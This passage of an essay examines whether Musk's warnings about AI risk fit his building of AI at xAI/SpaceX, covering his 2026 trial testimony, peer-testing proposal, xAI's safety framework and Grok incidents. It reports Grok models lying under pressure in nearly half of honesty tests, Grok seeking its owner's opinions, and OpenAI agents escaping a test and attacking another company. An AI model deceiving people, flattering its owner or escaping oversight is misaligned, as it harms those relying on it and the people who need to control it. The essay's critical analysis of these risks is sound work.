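Musk repeated his warnings under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit business. On his first day as a witness, he told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and contrasted *Terminator* with *Star Trek*, his example of a good outcome (Roytburg, 2026). TechRadar's *‘The worst-case situation is where it is a Terminator situation’* takes its headline from his testimony. That January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he had said AI could surpass all human intelligence around 2030, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk's 4 court words just changed the AI debate*.

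The argument he built on this was difficult for him to make as the owner of xAI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he testified that people could prevent AI from "killing us all" only by keeping profit-seekers away from it, and that the people building it should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". He then acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company, and its new owner, SpaceX, was weeks away from selling shares.

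At trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk what he knew about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal term for the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. "Why would it be a card?" Musk replied. xAI publishes such documents itself under the name "model cards". Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) lists this exchange among his worst moments, along with a lost fight to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial. The slip suggests that Musk does not spend much time on documents that report a laboratory's safety work, though it proves little about xAI's engineers.

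Savitt implied through hours of questions that Musk worried more whenever someone else was in charge. The record partly supports this. Musk was most worried about Google when Google led the field, and about OpenAI after he had left it. But his support for SB 1047 does not fit the pattern, since he was in charge of xAI at the time.

The trial did not settle whether Musk was right about the danger. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rodgers said, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI" (Piedmont Exedra). She let Russell testify for Musk's side but barred him from giving his opinion on the likelihood of extinction. Russell told the court that the "winner-take-all" struggle over AI was itself a threat, the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported, a criticism that applies to xAI as well as OpenAI. The jury rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI and Sam Altman in May (Tabios, 2026).

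### "Dario is right"

On September 12, 2026, 22 days before Musk announced the name SpaceXSI, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted leading developers to improve their models more slowly, so that safety work could keep up, and to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. An hour later Musk shared the essay on X with the words "Dario is right."

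Several reporters took this as support for a slowdown. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) described Musk as agreeing with Amodei. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) counted him among three chief executives calling for a global slowdown. The post surprised Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, because Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier calls of this kind from the industry. That may be true of the more recent calls, but he had signed the best-known call in 2023.

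Three days later, at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, Musk explained that he had meant something narrower. He said he agreed with Amodei that the danger was very great and might grow exponentially as models improved. 李 reports in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* that Musk was not endorsing a particular plan for regulation. The headlines about a slowdown therefore overstated his position.

Musk proposed that competitors test one another's models before release, instead of each company "grading its own homework". A developer would give rivals access to a new model through its programming interface, and the rivals would run their own safety tests. Records of the tests would show whether a rival had tried to copy the model. He compared the scheme to the American film industry's age ratings, which studios adopted to avoid government censorship, and said companies could begin at once without waiting for the United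 Nations. Congress might still create a regulator later.

Peer testing would help catch faults that developers often overlook in their own models. But it would not slow companies down much, and each could still release a model that its rivals thought dangerous. 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) reports that Musk named xAI among the companies that could take part, so he was evidently willing, at least in principle, to have others examine Grok.

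Musk also accused his competitors of contradicting themselves, saying it was absurd for people at OpenAI and Anthropic to put the odds of destroying humanity at 10 percent and then ask investors how many shares they wanted. The accusation applies at least as well to him. He had publicly put the odds at 10 to 20 percent, and SpaceX had held the largest share offering on record three months before the summit. Altman, by contrast, had just said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because it had too much safety work to do.

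Musk also joked about the subject that week. Asked about AI ending humanity, he replied that he didn't want to disappoint anyone but everyone would die one day anyway, according to Topçu (2026), in *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zeka" açıklaması*. His jokes are poor evidence of what he believes, because he also jokes about things he cares about.

In *Dario Is Right*, Grech (2026) argues that Musk gave up nothing by making his three-word endorsement. On September 14 Trump called the premise of Amodei's essay a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Grech complains that neither Altman nor Musk then defended what he had endorsed. This is a little unfair to Musk, who repeated the next day that AI was very dangerous. But his proposal at the summit included no new law, so he could warn about the danger without opposing Trump's policy.

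SpaceX released Grok 4.7 on September 21, six days after the summit. This does not show that Musk ignored his endorsement, because "pacing" does not mean stopping. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. But the release was a chance to try peer testing, and Deutscher's report mentions no tests by rivals. SpaceX said the model set records on two tests of whether AI refuses dangerous requests, one in biology and one in hacking.

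### Whether critics raised the charge

No critic appears to have argued in print that the rename contradicts Musk's warnings. Reuters, Chu, Constantin and Frank wrote about its connection to Trump, and TechSpot mainly doubted that the rename would happen. Pearl came closest by mentioning the cover of Bostrom's book, but was writing about surrender to Trump.

TechRadar said in a headline that the rebrand was "running ahead of the technology". Its complaint is that the name is empty because it promises more than today's systems can do. Critics who see a contradiction, however, have to assume that the company has some prospect of building superintelligence, because otherwise it would not be creating the danger Musk described.

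Reporters may have missed this point because Trump was the bigger story that week. Critics had already accused the company of contradicting Musk's warnings before it had the new name. Savitt made a version of that charge in court, and Landymore (2026) made one in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, six weeks before the rename. The argument about the name SpaceXSI therefore has to rely on an argument about Musk's decision to build AI at all.

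### The claim that he abandoned the warnings

The simplest explanation is that Musk stopped believing what he said in 2014. His more cheerful tone in 2025 supports this. So does the fact that he was not among the prominent signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* that October, although he had once given $10 million to the organisation behind it. In public, he went from asking governors for regulation to telling companies that they could regulate themselves.

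His statements in 2026 contradict this explanation. He told a jury in April that AI could kill everyone, and he called the danger very great at the summit in September, less than three weeks before the rename. He had a motive to sound worried in court, because his case depended on showing that OpenAI had betrayed a mission to protect humanity, but he had no such motive at the summit, where alarm about AI was more likely to hurt SpaceX's shares than help them.

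Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Musk, also thinks Musk is often sincere. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, he writes that Musk has many "sincerely held beliefs" that are very wrong. He also advises readers to ignore any timeline Musk gives. By that rule, Musk's Davos forecast for 2030 deserves less weight than his general fear.

Musk wanted regulation in 2017 and a pause in 2023, but by 2026 he was asking for neither as a first step. A person can consistently believe that a technology is dangerous and that nobody will stop it, but he then needs a good reason to help build it.

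### The claim that his laboratory is the safer builder

Musk gave such a reason in August 2026, at his first meeting with all of Cursor's staff after SpaceX bought the company. According to Landymore, who cites *The Information*, Musk said AI would inevitably become too advanced for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. Landymore finds this incomprehensible and asks why it matters who builds it first if nobody can control the result.

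Musk's comparison of training an AI to raising a very gifted child suggests an answer to the charge of contradiction. Parents cannot control an adult child, but how they raised the child still matters. Similarly, if the first superintelligence keeps the values its makers gave it, it matters a great deal who the makers are. Musk's reasoning is then coherent, but only if SpaceX would instill better values than Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Landymore notes that Musk did not make that case to the Cursor staff.

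The company's safety framework is a good test of this view because it sets out the risks the company will accept. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI promised to publish one. Its February 2025 draft covered only future models. The company missed its own May deadline for a final version and published it on August 20, six weeks after launching Grok 4.

The final framework covers two dangers, misuse by people and loss of control over the AI. For misuse, xAI's limit was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests on subjects such as biological weapons. For loss of control, the company relied largely on a test called MASK, which pressures a model to say something false and compares its answer with the one it gives without pressure. xAI would accept a model that lied in fewer than half the cases.

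This was a very generous limit. By the company's own measurements, Grok 4 lied 43 percent of the time and Grok 4.1, released that November, up to 49 percent, so both passed. Both were more honest than Grok 2, which lied 63 percent of the time when the test's designers measured it. But Musk's theory of safety is that an AI devoted to truth will be good for humanity, and a company that believed this would surely set a stricter limit than 50 percent.

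Outside assessors gave xAI low marks for safety and risk management. The Future of Life Institute regularly has a panel of experts grade AI developers on safety. xAI received a D- in December 2024 and a D in both July and December 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and no company did better than a D on plans to prevent existential risk. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored companies' risk management in July 2025 and gave xAI 18 percent, the lowest of the five large American developers it rated. Anthropic scored highest, with 35 percent.

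Dislike of Musk probably does not explain the Future of Life Institute's grades, since he paid for its first large research programme. The graders rely heavily on what companies publish, so they may undervalue work that xAI did in private. The grades also date from 2024 and 2025, before SpaceX bought the company. SpaceX has since agreed to hire outside auditors, whose findings could provide better evidence if they become public.

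Grok's failures have been unusually visible. In May 2025 it began telling X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to its instructions. In July, after the company had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and traced the episode to instructions that made the bot echo extremist posts. The day after Grok's posts, Musk launched Grok 4 and said AI would most likely be good for mankind.

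Users soon noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on disputed subjects. The company corrected this, and it had begun publishing Grok's instructions after the May incident, which few of its rivals did. Still, the searches for Musk's opinions weaken the theory of a truth-seeking AI more than Grok's other failures do, because they suggest how easily a model can learn to aim for its owner's approval instead of the truth.

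The most harmful failure came at the turn of 2026, when people used Grok on X to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of them apparently of children. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. xAI first limited image creation on X to paying subscribers, and only later blocked users from editing real people into revealing clothes. In February, a former employee told *The Verge* that safety was "a dead org at xAI". One anonymous former employee is a weak source, but the company's slow reaction to the images supports the claim.

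None of these incidents is the loss of control that Musk fears. OpenAI came closer to it in the summer of 2026, when its agents escaped from a test and attacked the company Hugging Face for what Musk says was a week before OpenAI noticed. He could fairly say that a rival with better grades had the more alarming accident, but that does not show that SpaceX would have prevented one. SpaceX's framework, its grades and its handling of Grok all suggest that it would build AI less carefully than its main competitors, however sincere Musk's intentions are.

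### The claim that the name says nothing about risk

If Musk meant the government's label, the name doesn't contradict his warnings. "SpaceXSI" then means the same as "SpaceXAI", and nobody thinks a company admits to endangering humanity by having "AI" in its name. The contracts and the job advert mostly support this reading, since they replace the old term with the new one.

Musk's follow-up post weakens this view. By adding the cover of *Superintelligence* to his announcement, he connected the new name to the book he had recommended as a warning in 2014. The book is subtitled *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, and most of it is about how a superintelligent machine could escape control. He may only have liked the coincidence of the words, but he was plainly aware of the older meaning when he chose the name.

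A company can also name itself after a danger because it takes that danger seriously. Ilya Sutskever did this with Safe Superintelligence, using "Safe" to specify the condition under which the company intends to build superintelligence. The name of Musk's company has no such word, but adding one would not have made Grok safer, and Anthropic has the best safety grades even though its name does not mention safety.

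If there is a contradiction, it began in 2023, when Musk started building the technology he had warned about. At Davos he said he expected AI to outdo all of humanity within about four years, and his company was already trying to lead the field. It would have been pursuing superintelligence in Bostrom's sense even if it had kept the name SpaceXAI.
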